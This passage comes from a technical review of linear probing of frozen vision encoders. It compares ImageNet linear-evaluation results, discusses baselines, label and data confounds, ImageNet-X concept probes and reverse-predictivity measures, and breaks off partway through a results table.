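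The random-initialisation baseline applies the probe to the same network with untrained weights. An untrained network still combines neighbouring pixels and applies nonlinear functions to the results. This alone can make concepts easier to decode, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Suppose a concept is present in half the images, so guessing scores 50 percent. If the probe scores 80 percent on the trained encoder and 72 percent on the untrained one, then 22 of the trained encoder's 30 points above guessing were already available without training.

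John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to find out how much of a probe's score comes from memorisation. They worked with language models and gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

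A control task for images needs something that recurs in both the training and test sets, as words do in text. One option is to give all the photographs in each ImageNet class the same label, chosen by coin toss. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs would not work, because no photograph appears in both sets and every probe would score about 50 percent. If a probe for "dark background" scores 85 percent and its control task scores 80, the probe may be identifying the object and using a learned association between its class and dark backgrounds. The size of the training set limits this strategy. If 700 training images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes, about half of the test images belong to classes the probe has never seen, so memorising class labels could give an accuracy of only about 75 percent.

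### Linear evaluation on ImageNet

The most common probing benchmark, linear evaluation, uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k. The probe trains on up to 1,281,167 images, more than 600 for each coordinate of a ResNet-50 feature vector, and the 50,000 validation images are the test set. A test set of this size gives a standard error of only 0.16 percentage points at 85 percent accuracy.

For several years, researchers compared self-supervised methods by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's images without labels and then fitting a linear probe to predict the classes from its features. The results below come from Cao and colleagues, who introduced PIC, the version of parametric instance discrimination with a projection head and a cosine softmax.

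| Training method for ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exemplar-CNN | 48.6% |
| Memory bank (Wu and colleagues) | 54.0% |
| PIC without cosine softmax, 200 epochs | 46.5% |
| PIC with cosine softmax, 200 epochs | 66.2% |
| PIC with sliding window, 1,600 epochs | 70.8% |
| SimCLR | 69.3% |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.1% |
| Supervised training on the class labels | 77.1% |

PIC showed that learned weight vectors could work as well as contrastive pairs on the full dataset. Part of its score comes from long training, since PIC with the sliding window reached only 60.4 percent after 50 epochs. SimCLR and MoCo-v2 process two views of each image per epoch and PIC processes one, so Cao and colleagues also compared the methods after 400 views per image. PIC scored 69.0 percent, MoCo-v2 67.5 and SimCLR 66.6.

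DIET's results come mostly from smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 trained with DIET scored 69.9 percent, against 69.0 for MoCo-v3, the best of the other methods listed in *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* for that network. With 10,000 test images, a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. DIET scored only 37.7 percent after 50 epochs and took 10,000 to reach 69.9. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the classes, DIET scored 73.5 percent, against 80.7 for SimCLR and 83.1 for the best SimCLR variant in the comparison, and these gaps are far too large to be sampling error.

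DIET still appears to have no published result on the full ImageNet-1k. In the closest test, which used 400,000 of its images, three kinds of network scored between 43.8 and 44.9 percent, compared with 64 to 72 percent for standard methods. DIET had less than a third of the images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Even for the memory-efficient version, Gan and colleagues claimed competitive accuracy only on small datasets. The evidence that parametric instance discrimination makes classes linearly decodable on the full dataset comes from PIC and from Liu and colleagues' system, both of which have a projection head, which the DIET theorem leaves out.

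### Frozen encoders in late 2026

Self-supervised encoders now score far higher than PIC did. A linear probe on the largest DINOv3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, reaches 88.4 percent on ImageNet. The best encoders trained with labels or captions reach about 89.5 percent.

Meta also distilled this model into smaller ones by training them to imitate it, but released an ImageNet probe only for the original. *CanViT* (2026) supplies probes for five of the smaller models. Running a large encoder is slow, so the researchers stored its outputs on disk and reused them to test many probe settings. The last column uses ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of the validation images that accepts any valid class for an image.

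| DINOv3 model | Original labels | ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 81.4% | 87.1% |
| ViT-S+/16 | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 89.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| ViT-H+/16 | 87.7% | 90.3% |

The smallest of these is about the size of a ResNet-50 and scores more than 10 points above PIC. But it had a much larger teacher, far more pretraining data and a newer architecture, and was probed on images of 512 by 512 pixels, so we can't credit the improvement to the training task alone.

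In October 2026, *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (Seitzer, Oquab and colleagues) introduced a method called JEM and compared it with other large encoders. The segmentation column in the next table shows how well a linear probe on the patch vectors labels each part of a scene, measured as the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining images | ImageNet classes | Segmentation (ADE20k) |
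|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 7 billion | 1.7 billion | 89.0% | 55.9 |
| DINOv2, retrained | 7 billion | 140 million | 87.7% | 51.9 |
| WebSSL | 7 billion | 2 billion | 87.5% | 42.2 |
| JEM | 7 billion | 140 million | 86.9% | 54.4 |
| LingBot-Vision | 1 billion | 163 million | 86.5% | 53.6 |

DINOv3 was still the most accurate on classes. But the class scores come from an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each patch of each image before it classifies the result. This probe is a nonlinear decoder, so its 89.0 percent for DINOv3 measures something slightly different from the linear probe's 88.4 percent.

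### What distorts the comparisons

*Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) reports that linear evaluation is highly sensitive to the probe's settings. When its authors applied the settings from an earlier method, DINO, to their own encoder, accuracy was well below what they expected from a nearest-neighbour test, which classifies each image by the labels of the most similar training images. Other groups had searched between 30 and more than 100 combinations of settings. A method whose authors try more settings can look better without having a better encoder.

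*Why Prototypes Collapse* prefers the nearest-neighbour test because it needs no such search. However, that test depends on distances between representations, so a representation could satisfy the DIET theorem perfectly and still score badly.

A related problem is choosing settings by their score on the test images, which can inflate the reported accuracy. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* reports the best validation accuracy over several learning rates, and *CanViT* chose its settings by ReaL accuracy on the same validation images that it reports. On ImageNet this probably matters little. The best of 100 equally good settings with independent errors would beat their average by about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.4 points. Real settings make similar errors, which reduces the effect. On the 300-image test for a rare concept, the same calculation gives almost 6 points.

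Copying results from other papers can distort comparisons much more. *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* lists six published results for plain SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, ranging from 53.8 to 65.8 percent. DIET's 63.8 percent is higher than five of them and lower than the sixth. Retesting every encoder in the same way is fairer. *IdEst* (2026) does this for many self-supervised models, using the same 14 learning rates for each.

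Each ImageNet photograph has exactly one label, even if it shows several objects, and some labels are wrong. If a picture of a desk with a monitor and a keyboard is labeled "desk", a probe that predicts "monitor" gets no credit.

In *CanViT*, switching to ReaL labels raises the smallest model's accuracy by 5.7 points and the largest one's by 2.7, narrowing the gap between them from 6.3 points to 3.2. Much of the larger model's advantage on the original labels may therefore come from predicting which of several valid labels ImageNet uses. The two largest models also swap places, though they differ by only about 0.1 points. The researchers tuned the probes for ReaL, so the scores on the original labels might be slightly higher with other settings.

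Single labels may particularly disadvantage instance discrimination. Cao and colleagues mapped which parts of an image produced the strongest responses in PIC and in a supervised network. The maps were usually similar, but in images with several objects, PIC tended to respond to all of them, while the supervised network concentrated on the labelled one. Responding to every object helps distinguish one image from another but makes the labelled object harder to identify.

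**Pretraining data.** PIC was trained only on ImageNet images. *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes DINOv3's training set as a curated selection of 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the training set for DINOv2, the previous version, consists of web images similar to those in several benchmark datasets, including ImageNet's training images. The training uses no class labels, but the choice of images favours the kinds of object on which researchers later test the encoder.

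Meta removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images from the DINOv2 training data. It hasn't documented any such removal for DINOv3, or listed the datasets that guided the selection of training images, so the training set could include some ImageNet validation images. The effect on a probe is probably small because the model would have seen those images without their labels, but nobody outside Meta can check this.

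Researchers can separate the effect of the method from that of the data by training different methods on the same images. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, uses DINOv3's public recipe on ImageNet-1k alone. Seitzer and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with 1 billion parameters. The model scored 86.5 percent after training on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images, and 86.9 percent after training on 140 million web images, ten times as many. With 300 million parameters and only ImageNet-1k's images, DINOv2 still reached 83.8 percent, which suggests that most of the progress since PIC does not depend on enormous datasets.

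### What class accuracy leaves out

A score of 100 percent in linear evaluation on ImageNet requires only about 10 bits of information per image, enough to identify one of 1,000 equally common classes. An encoder that output only the correct class of each photograph would achieve that score, but a probe could recover an object's position, size or colour from it only as far as the class predicts them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' encoder behaved somewhat like this when trained with small crops and colour shifts. It separated the classes perfectly but lost most of the information about object hue.

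The large encoders show a milder version of this. WebSSL is 0.6 points more accurate than JEM on ImageNet's classes but 12 points worse at segmentation, which requires knowing where things are. Its errors in estimating the distance to objects in indoor scenes are also about 50% larger, so choosing between the two by class accuracy would mean choosing the worse encoder for position and depth.

Some researchers now probe for such properties directly. *PoseBench* (2026), for instance, tests what frozen encoders capture about an object's pose, which class labels deliberately ignore. Other properties are partly predictable from the class. Leopards usually have spots, so a probe for "spotted" can do well on an encoder that separates the classes, even if it fails on a spotted bookcase.

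## Decoding named concepts from controlled images and ImageNet-X

To probe for position or size, researchers need images labelled with those factors. The labels are exact when a program or a machine sets each factor in the image. Ordinary photographs are more realistic, but researchers have to ask people to describe what they see in them, which gives much less precise labels.

### Images whose factors are known

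Reizinger and colleagues used five datasets that are standard in research on disentanglement:

- dSprites shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, at different positions, scales and rotations.
- Shapes 3D shows a simple solid in a coloured room.
- MPI3D shows an object on a robotic arm, in a rendered version and in photographs of the real arm.
- Cars3D shows computer models of cars from different angles.
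- smallNORB consists of photographs of toys taken from measured angles.

On each dataset, they trained two networks to classify objects only by category. One was a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every input to every unit, and the other was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network (CNN). They then tried to predict the other factors linearly from the 512 numbers each network outputs. They left out factors that repeat after a full turn, such as rotation in dSprites, because a network may represent these along a curve.

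The table gives the correlation between the true and predicted values, averaged over three training runs. In the pixel column, the input is the raw image.

| Dataset and factor | Pixels | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites, scale | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Shapes 3D, azimuth | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
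| MPI3D rendered, horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI3D rendered, vertical position | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| MPI3D real, horizontal position | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| MPI3D real, vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Cars3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

R-squared is roughly the square of the correlation, so correlations make decoding look better than R-squared does. The CNN's correlation of 0.99 for position in dSprites corresponds to 98 percent of the variance, but its 0.71 for vertical position in the real MPI3D photographs corresponds to only about 50 percent. For vertical position in those photographs, the pixels already account for 19 percent and the MLP for 29 percent.

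At the other extreme, pixels alone nearly solve position in dSprites. If each pixel is weighted by its horizontal distance from the centre of the image, negative on the left, the weights of the white pixels add up to the shape's area times its position. This sum would track position perfectly if the area were constant, but dSprites has six scales, evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, so the largest version of a shape has four times the area of the smallest. Ignoring the differences in area between the three shapes, the correlation between the sum and position is 0.92, the same value Reizinger and colleagues measured. They conclude that a nonlinear network is needed in every setting, but for this factor the network only improves on an already good estimate. Azimuth in Shapes 3D is a much better example of that need, since the pixels give almost nothing and the CNN gives 0.93.

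The CNN usually did better than the MLP, which Reizinger and colleagues attribute to the CNN being well suited to images. On Cars3D and smallNORB, however, the MLP did better on elevation even though the CNN did better on the category it was trained to predict, so learning the training task better doesn't always make the other factors easier to decode.

These results are good evidence that the factors are linearly decodable, but weaker evidence for the theorem that is supposed to explain why. The theorem requires the classes to differ along every latent factor. In dSprites, each of the three shapes appears at every position and scale, so a network could discard position and still reach the lowest possible loss. Three shapes are also too few to span the four remaining factors. The other datasets also combine every category with every value of the other factors.

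The representations still encoded position, so something other than the optimum of the loss must have preserved it. Convolutional layers preserve spatial information until late in the network, and once a network classifies the shapes correctly, the loss does little to remove the remaining position information. An untrained network of the same design would have shown how much of the result comes from the architecture. Reizinger and colleagues included untrained networks in their ImageNet-X experiment, but their published results for these five datasets compare the trained networks only with pixels.

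### How annotators labelled ImageNet-X

ImageNet-X contains all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs and a random 12,000 of its training photographs. An annotator compared each photograph with its three prototypes, ticked every factor that set it apart, described the differences in a sentence or so, and named the main one in a single word. For a photograph of a cow in the sea, one annotator ticked six factors, including pose, background and "smaller", and gave the main difference as "beach, far-away".

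The sixteen factors fall into a few groups:

- where and how the object appears: pose (which includes a different location in the image), partial view, smaller, larger
- what is around or in front of it: background, multiple objects, blocked by another object, blocked by a person
- lighting and medium: brighter, darker, style (such as a sketch)
- the object itself: colour, shape, texture, pattern, subcategory (such as a minivan among cars)

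Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had several people review a subset of the annotators' work, but the final label for each photograph comes from one person. The labels also depend on how annotators used the form. They ticked "pattern" for 31 percent of the validation photographs and 57 percent of the training photographs, although both sets come from the same collection and are unlikely to differ that much. The form for the training photographs was slightly different, with separate boxes for pose and location, and the annotators may also have interpreted "pattern" more loosely.

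The prototypes are also unusually easy to recognise. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested 115 models on the prototypes, all more accurate than the ResNet-50, and the average accuracy was 99.4 percent. Easy photographs probably show the object large and well lit, which would explain why annotators ticked "smaller" for 2,866 validation photographs but "larger" for 390, and "darker" for 515 but "brighter" for 95.

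Only 95 of the 50,000 photographs are labelled as brighter than their prototypes, and the true number is very likely higher. Annotators probably ticked lighting only when it stood out, and often skipped it when the pose and background had also changed. If so, many of the photographs without a tick are brighter too, and even a perfect measure of brightness would disagree with some of the labels.

### What "larger" means for a mouse and a truck

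Most ImageNet-X labels record how a photograph differs from the norm for its class. To use invented numbers, if a computer mouse fills 60 percent of the frame in the prototypes and a truck fills 30 percent, a probe for "larger" has to account for both the object's class and how much of the frame it fills.

| Photograph | Share of frame | Share in prototypes | "Larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse on a desk | 50% | 60% | no |
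| close-up of a mouse | 80% | 60% | yes |
| truck across a field | 20% | 30% | no |
| truck at the kerb | 50% | 30% | yes |

The mouse on the desk and the truck at the kerb fill the same share of the frame but get opposite labels. A probe that used only that share would therefore get at least one of the four wrong. The size of real mice and trucks is irrelevant.

A linear probe can solve the problem if the encoder also makes the class linearly decodable. The probe subtracts 30 points from the object's share of the frame when the object is a mouse, which gives 20, 50, 20 and 50, and answers "yes" above 35. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, each with its own typical share, and annotators ticked "larger" for 390 validation photographs, fewer than one for every two classes. A probe can't learn 1,000 separate corrections from so few examples, so it could do badly on "larger" even if the encoder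 represented every object's share perfectly.

The label "larger" gives the direction of a difference from the prototypes, whereas "pose", "colour", "background", "shape", "texture" and "pattern" record only that there is a difference. Since "pose" includes location, an object that is central in the prototypes is labelled as differing in pose whether it appears at the left edge or the right. Suppose an encoder represents horizontal position linearly and a linear probe has nothing else to go on. With one threshold, the probe can pick out the objects on the right or those on the left, but not both. If the two sides are equally common, its balanced accuracy cannot exceed 75 percent. It could do better only if the representation also included something like the square of the position.

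The theorem predicts that a probe can decode latent factors, which is different from predicting that it can decode these six labels. A poor score on "colour" would therefore not refute the theorem, and a very good score would require more than the theorem guarantees.

### The ImageNet-X probes

Reizinger and colleagues probed a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer that outputs 768 numbers. Both were trained on ImageNet's class labels rather than by instance discrimination, so this experiment tests the supervised version of the theorem.

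Reizinger and colleagues fitted the probes to the layer just before the classification head, using the balanced 70/30 splits and ten random seeds described earlier. They also fitted probes to the pixel baseline and to untrained versions of both networks, for five inputs in total. They added a seventeenth concept, whether the photograph's ImageNet class number was below 500. Animals come first in ImageNet's numbering, so this concept mostly separates animals from objects.

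That makes 85 combinations of a concept and an input. For each combination, Reizinger and colleagues used a t-test to compare the ten accuracies with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With 85 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05, about four would pass by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.05/85, or about 0.0006.

Probes on the trained networks passed this test for most of the concepts, including texture and shape. They also did well on the seventeenth concept, as expected when the networks were trained on class labels. The ResNet-50 did slightly better than the ViT-B/16, perhaps because it gives the probe 2,048 numbers instead of 768. The main results are shown in a bar chart without exact values, so it is hard to tell how far the probes beat guessing.

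Probes could also decode "darker" and "brighter" from the untrained networks or the pixels. This makes sense, because the average brightness of a photograph is a weighted sum of its pixels.

The first version of the experiment, from October 2024, did not balance the concepts. Reizinger and colleagues instead compared each probe with one fitted to shuffled labels, and scored both by accuracy, correlation and F1, which accounts for false positives and missed positives. Trained networks also beat this shuffled baseline. But the balanced version, which uses untrained networks and pixels as baselines, is much more informative because some concepts are so rare.

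### How certain these results are

Balancing leaves very few photographs for some concepts. The next table shows the set sizes after applying the 70/30 split and balancing to the validation photographs. The last column gives the margin around 50 percent that would contain a guessing probe's accuracy on 95 out of 100 test sets of that size.

| Concept | Photographs ticked | Balanced test set | Margin at chance |
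|---|---|---|---|
| pose | 39,862 | about 6,080 | ±1.3 points |
| texture | 878 | about 530 | ±4.3 points |
| darker | 515 | about 310 | ±5.6 points |
| larger | 390 | about 230 | ±6.4 points |
| blocked by another object | 219 | about 130 | ±8.6 points |
| brighter | 95 | about 57 | ±13 points |

Averaging over ten seeds helps less than the t-test assumes, because the test treats the ten accuracies as independent even though all ten splits share the same positives. If a few of the 95 "brighter" photographs happen to be easy to classify, they raise the accuracy in many splits, which makes the p-values too small.

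In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a rough correction for the dependence between repeated splits. With ten 70/30 splits, it makes the standard error about 2.3 times larger. A result that had only just met the threshold of 0.0006 would then have a p-value of about 0.05, far too high for 85 tests. Large effects on common concepts would easily remain significant, but small effects on rare concepts might not. Dividing 0.05 by 85 accounts for the number of tests but not for the dependence between splits.

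A probe could also beat guessing by recognising the class. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes into 17 broad groups and found that the factors are spread unevenly among them. Photographs of dogs, for example, are marked less often than average for pattern, colour, shape and "smaller", and more often for pose and background. Clothing and home appliances are marked more often for pattern and colour. A probe for "pattern" can therefore gain some accuracy by predicting "no" for dogs, which are very easy to identify from the representations of networks trained on class labels. The concepts also overlap. "Larger" tends to occur with "partial view", probably because a close-up often cuts off part of the object, so a probe for one may partly detect the other.

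A probe could also use a less obvious shortcut, which is to detect how hard a photograph is to classify. Photographs marked for texture, for being partly blocked or for subcategory are about twice as common among a Vision Transformer's mistakes as in the whole validation set, while the prototypes are the photographs that were easiest for a ResNet-50 to classify. The last layer of a classifier may well reflect how confidently it classifies the object, so a probe for "texture" could partly be detecting hard photographs. In that case, it would do better on the trained networks than on the untrained ones without detecting any texture.

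Pairing each positive with a negative from the same class would remove the first shortcut. This would be possible even for rare concepts, because ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class. Removing the second shortcut would also require the two photographs in each pair to be about equally hard to classify. Without such controls, the experiment shows that many ImageNet-X labels are linearly predictable from supervised encoders, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the concept itself.

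### From class labels to instance labels

No one appears to have published ImageNet-X probes of an encoder trained by parametric instance discrimination. Both versions of Reizinger and colleagues' experiment used supervised encoders. Juhos and colleagues tested whether DIET recovers latent factors, but on synthetic data. The linear probes in *Occam's Razor for Self Supervised Learning* predict each dataset's own classes. Gan and colleagues suggested that DIET captures more latent information, based on the rank of its embeddings.

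The case for expecting similar results from DIET is therefore mainly theoretical. The same proof covers both kinds of training, but class labels and instance labels favour different factors. Supervised training doesn't require a network to distinguish two photographs of leopards, so it doesn't directly encourage the network to keep the background or the pose. DIET does require the network to tell the two photographs apart, which might make both concepts easier to decode. But DIET also relies on strong colour shifts and crops, which discourage an encoder from keeping colour and size. DIET could plausibly do better than the supervised encoders on "background" and worse on "colour" or "larger".

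Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did include self-supervised encoders in their own study, but they asked a different question. They tested whether models still recognised the object when a factor changed. To do this, they chose the most important difference for each photograph, using the annotator's description, and compared the error rate for each factor with the model's overall error rate:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

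A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. Across 2,200 models, supervised and self-supervised encoders had trouble with mostly the same factors. Self-supervised encoders were slightly more robust to several of them, including colour, texture, "larger" and "darker".

The largest gap described is between a supervised ResNet-50 and SimCLR on photographs with multiple objects, where the ratio was 2.03 for the supervised network and 1.22 for SimCLR. This fits with PIC's tendency to respond to every object in an image, but the gap could be partly due to chance because only 41 validation photographs had multiple objects as their main difference.

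Robustness to a factor also doesn't reliably show whether a probe can decode it. If an encoder discarded all colour information, a change of colour could never cause a mistake, but no probe could decode colour either. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained supervised ResNet-50s with increasingly strong colour shifts, the networks became more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. The networks may have improved by representing colour separately from the object's identity or by discarding colour. The error ratio is the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require a probe for colour.

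### Concept probes of other self-supervised encoders

The closest direct evidence comes from the DINO family of encoders, which learn without class labels or a weight vector for each image. They use self-distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher network's output on different crops of the same image.

Kutluozen and colleagues provide the cleanest result on position. They decoded where people and animals stand in their cartoon scenes. They also rendered images along a path through three latent factors and recovered the path from DINOv3-B/16's representations with a linear map. When they probed the same encoder on dSprites, Shapes 3D and MPI3D, the factors often accounted for little of the representation's variation even when decoding accuracy was high. DINOv3-B/16 was trained to imitate a much larger model, so the results can't be credited entirely to self-distillation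 on images.

Colour is harder to test because an encoder may have learned what colour an object usually is. A probe that predicts "yellow" for a photograph of a banana may be using the colour in the picture or the banana's identity. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) addresses this problem by probing five encoders for objects' usual colours. They include the self-supervised encoders DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, the latter trained to fill in hidden parts of an image, as well as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text.

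The researchers fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and every version of the images. They put all images of an object class in either the training set or the test set, so a probe could not learn from some bananas that bananas are yellow and then be tested on others. Accuracy fell when they removed colour from the images, so the probes had relied at least partly on visible colour rather than on the identity of the object. The ImageNet-X probes were not tested on held-out object classes or on images with the colour removed.

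Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, looked for information within a concept, such as what kind of animal a photograph shows. Their method approximates a representation as a sum of parts, one for each labelled concept in the image:

f(x) ≈ v₁ + v₂ + … + v_S, with v_j = B_j a_j.

The columns of B_j are learned vectors belonging to concept j, and the coefficients a_j are never negative. While fitting the vectors, the method sets a_j to zero for every image without concept j. One can then find photographs with a similar animal by comparing only their "animal" parts.

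Li and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 and three versions of CLIP, with five datasets. Searching by a concept's part of the representation found better matches than searching by the whole representation. It also matched finer categories better, although the method had seen only the general labels. The representations evidently contain distinctions within a concept in a form that a linear model can use. But these concepts are mostly kinds of object or scene, so the result is closer to a test of class accuracy than of size or texture.

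The evidence on pose is mixed, and much of it depends on the layer. *PoseBench* describes earlier probes of large vision encoders that recovered the depth and orientation of surfaces well from a single view, but matching points on the same object across very different viewpoints worked much less well. An encoder can thus represent the visible surface accurately without representing the object consistently across viewpoints. *PoseBench* also describes FoundPose, which estimates the pose of unfamiliar objects by matching DINOv2's patch vectors. Of the few layers its developers compared, an intermediate one gave the most reliable matches.

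*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested every layer of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and a supervised Vision Transformer on problems that require comparing objects across rotations. It suggests that CLIP might keep information about pose because captions sometimes mention an object's orientation or the viewpoint. ImageNet's class labels and DIET's image numbers never include this information. If DIET keeps information about pose, the reason would have to be that it helps to tell one photograph from another.

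## What an accurate probe does not show about the representation

A linear probe can read an object's position from DINOv3's output. In October 2026, Kutluozen and colleagues found that this is not reliable evidence that position is one of the main directions in which the representation varies, because a wide enough network can pass the same probe without any training. A probe can also succeed by reading a different concept that tends to occur alongside the intended one, or find information that the network never uses.

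### Why random features can be enough

An untrained network computes many arbitrary nonlinear functions of an image's pixels, known as random features. None of them measures position, but many vary somewhat with it, and training a probe can find weights that cancel most of the unwanted variation.

The mathematics goes back to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht in 2007. Suppose a factor z equals a weighted average over all the features that a random network could have had. An actual network with d features contains a random sample of them, and the same weighted average over the sample approximates z, much as a poll approximates an election result. The expected squared error is at most

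K²R²/d,

where K is the largest size a feature can have and R measures how large the weights must be. R is small for factors that vary smoothly with the image and large for factors that change abruptly.

For a factor with variance 1 and features no larger than 1, a network with 768 features has an expected error of at most 9/768, or about 0.01, when R is 3. A linear function of its output can then predict nearly all of the factor's variance. When R is 30, the bound is about 1.2, which is no better than always guessing the mean. The result therefore covers only smooth factors. It also shows only that good weights exist, and a probe trained on few labelled images may not find them.

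### Two representations with the same probe score

Suppose the first two coordinates of two encoders' representations are an object's horizontal and vertical position, each with variance 1. The first encoder has no other coordinates. The second has 98 more, also with variance 1, and each is a complicated function of the image that is uncorrelated with position. A probe decodes position perfectly from both encoders, but position accounts for all of the variance in the first and only 2 percent in the second.

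The extra coordinates may depend nonlinearly on position. If we move the object over a square grid, the first representation traces a flat sheet, while the second can trace a sheet that bends through many other dimensions. Kutluozen and colleagues call the flat case a linear world model and the curved one a kernel machine, after a family of methods that apply linear predictors to many fixed nonlinear features. They argue that the part of the representation that a probe does not use can matter when the encoder is given unfamiliar images, or when someone edits the representation along the probe's direction.

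The DIET theorem predicts that the representation is a linear function of the factors, and that the factors can be linearly decoded from the representation. The ImageNet-X probes tested only whether concepts can be linearly decoded from the representation, which is a much weaker requirement.

### Predicting the representation from the factors

Reverse predictivity is the share of the representation's variance that a linear function of the factors can predict:

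R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E[f(x)]‖²,

where E is the average over images, and W and μ are the matrix and offset that make the error smallest. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, introduced the idea to compare neural networks with monkeys' brains. As York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) explains, networks predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons did not predict many of the networks' internal features. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

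A score of 1 is often out of reach. A linear function of r independent factors can fill at most r directions of the representation, so it cannot account for more variance than the r largest directions contain. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the representation's principal directions, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Kutluozen and colleagues report R²_rev divided by this ceiling alongside the raw score.

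Their second measure, spectral concentration, measures whether the factors occupy the directions of largest variance. It is the average share of variance that is linear in the factors, after keeping only the r largest directions and rescaling each to the same variance. Suppose a representation has three directions with variances 6, 3 and 1, and a single factor determines the second one exactly. Reverse predictivity is 0.3, half the ceiling of 0.6. With r = 1, spectral concentration is 0, because the largest direction is unrelated to the factor.

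The third measure is a transfer test, in which a probe is fitted on images in one visual style and tested on images in another. If the encoder represents position the same way in both styles, the probe should still work.

### A simulation with two factors

To check the measures, Kutluozen and colleagues drew the values of two factors at random from a square and passed them through 256 fixed random cosine functions, whose outputs replaced an image. A small neural network then turned these 256 numbers into a representation. They trained some networks to predict the two factors through a linear readout and left others untrained.

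Forward decoding from the untrained networks was already close to perfect at a width of about 100. The next table shows the results at a width of 1,024.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Variance in the two largest directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 25% |
| trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 80% |
| trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.6% |

Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps because a readout needs large weights to recover a factor from a direction with little variance. Penalising those weights leads the network to give the factors more of the variance. DIET also has a linear head, so weight decay might have a similar effect there. But it would favour whatever distinguishes the training images, which may not be the factors a researcher later probes.

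A probe fitted to the middle of the square and tested on the edges also did fairly well on the untrained network, with an R² of 0.89 compared with 1.00 for both trained networks. Wide random networks can therefore pass a mild transfer test.

The untrained network looks much better when its reverse R² is expressed as a share of the ceiling. Its two largest directions contain only 25 percent of the variance, so a reverse R² of 0.2 is about four fifths of the maximum possible. A high share of the ceiling is therefore not enough to identify a linear world model.

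### Pretrained encoders on cartoon scenes

The cartoon scenes described earlier, which Kutluozen and colleagues call SVG-World, come in two styles with the same layouts. AquaWorld shows the people with a dolphin and a turtle, and WestWorld with two horses. Each style has 10,000 images, and the main tests concern the 12 numbers that set the positions of the people and animals.

The linear probes described earlier predicted positions from DINOv3-B/16's class token with an average R² of 0.88. In the other direction, the positions predicted only 18 percent of the representation's variance, compared with 2 percent for the same network before training. In AquaWorld, the trained encoder reached 0.35 of its ceiling and the untrained one 0.05.

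The forward comparison depends heavily on the penalty on the probe's weights. With one fixed penalty, the untrained network's forward R² was 0.33. But its features had 14 to 29 times less variance than the trained network's, so its probe needed larger weights and the penalty lowered its score more. With a tuned penalty, its score doubled to 0.66, while the trained encoder's rose only to 0.91. Under the fixed penalty, much of what the architecture already provided would therefore have been credited to training. Training helped most with the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, the average R² for their positions was 0.17 before training and 0.87 after.

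The next table covers seven encoders with tuned penalties. Each cell lists the trained encoder's score, then the untrained one's. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions for a probe trained on the other style.

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Cross-style correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
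| DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B/16 (class labels) | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
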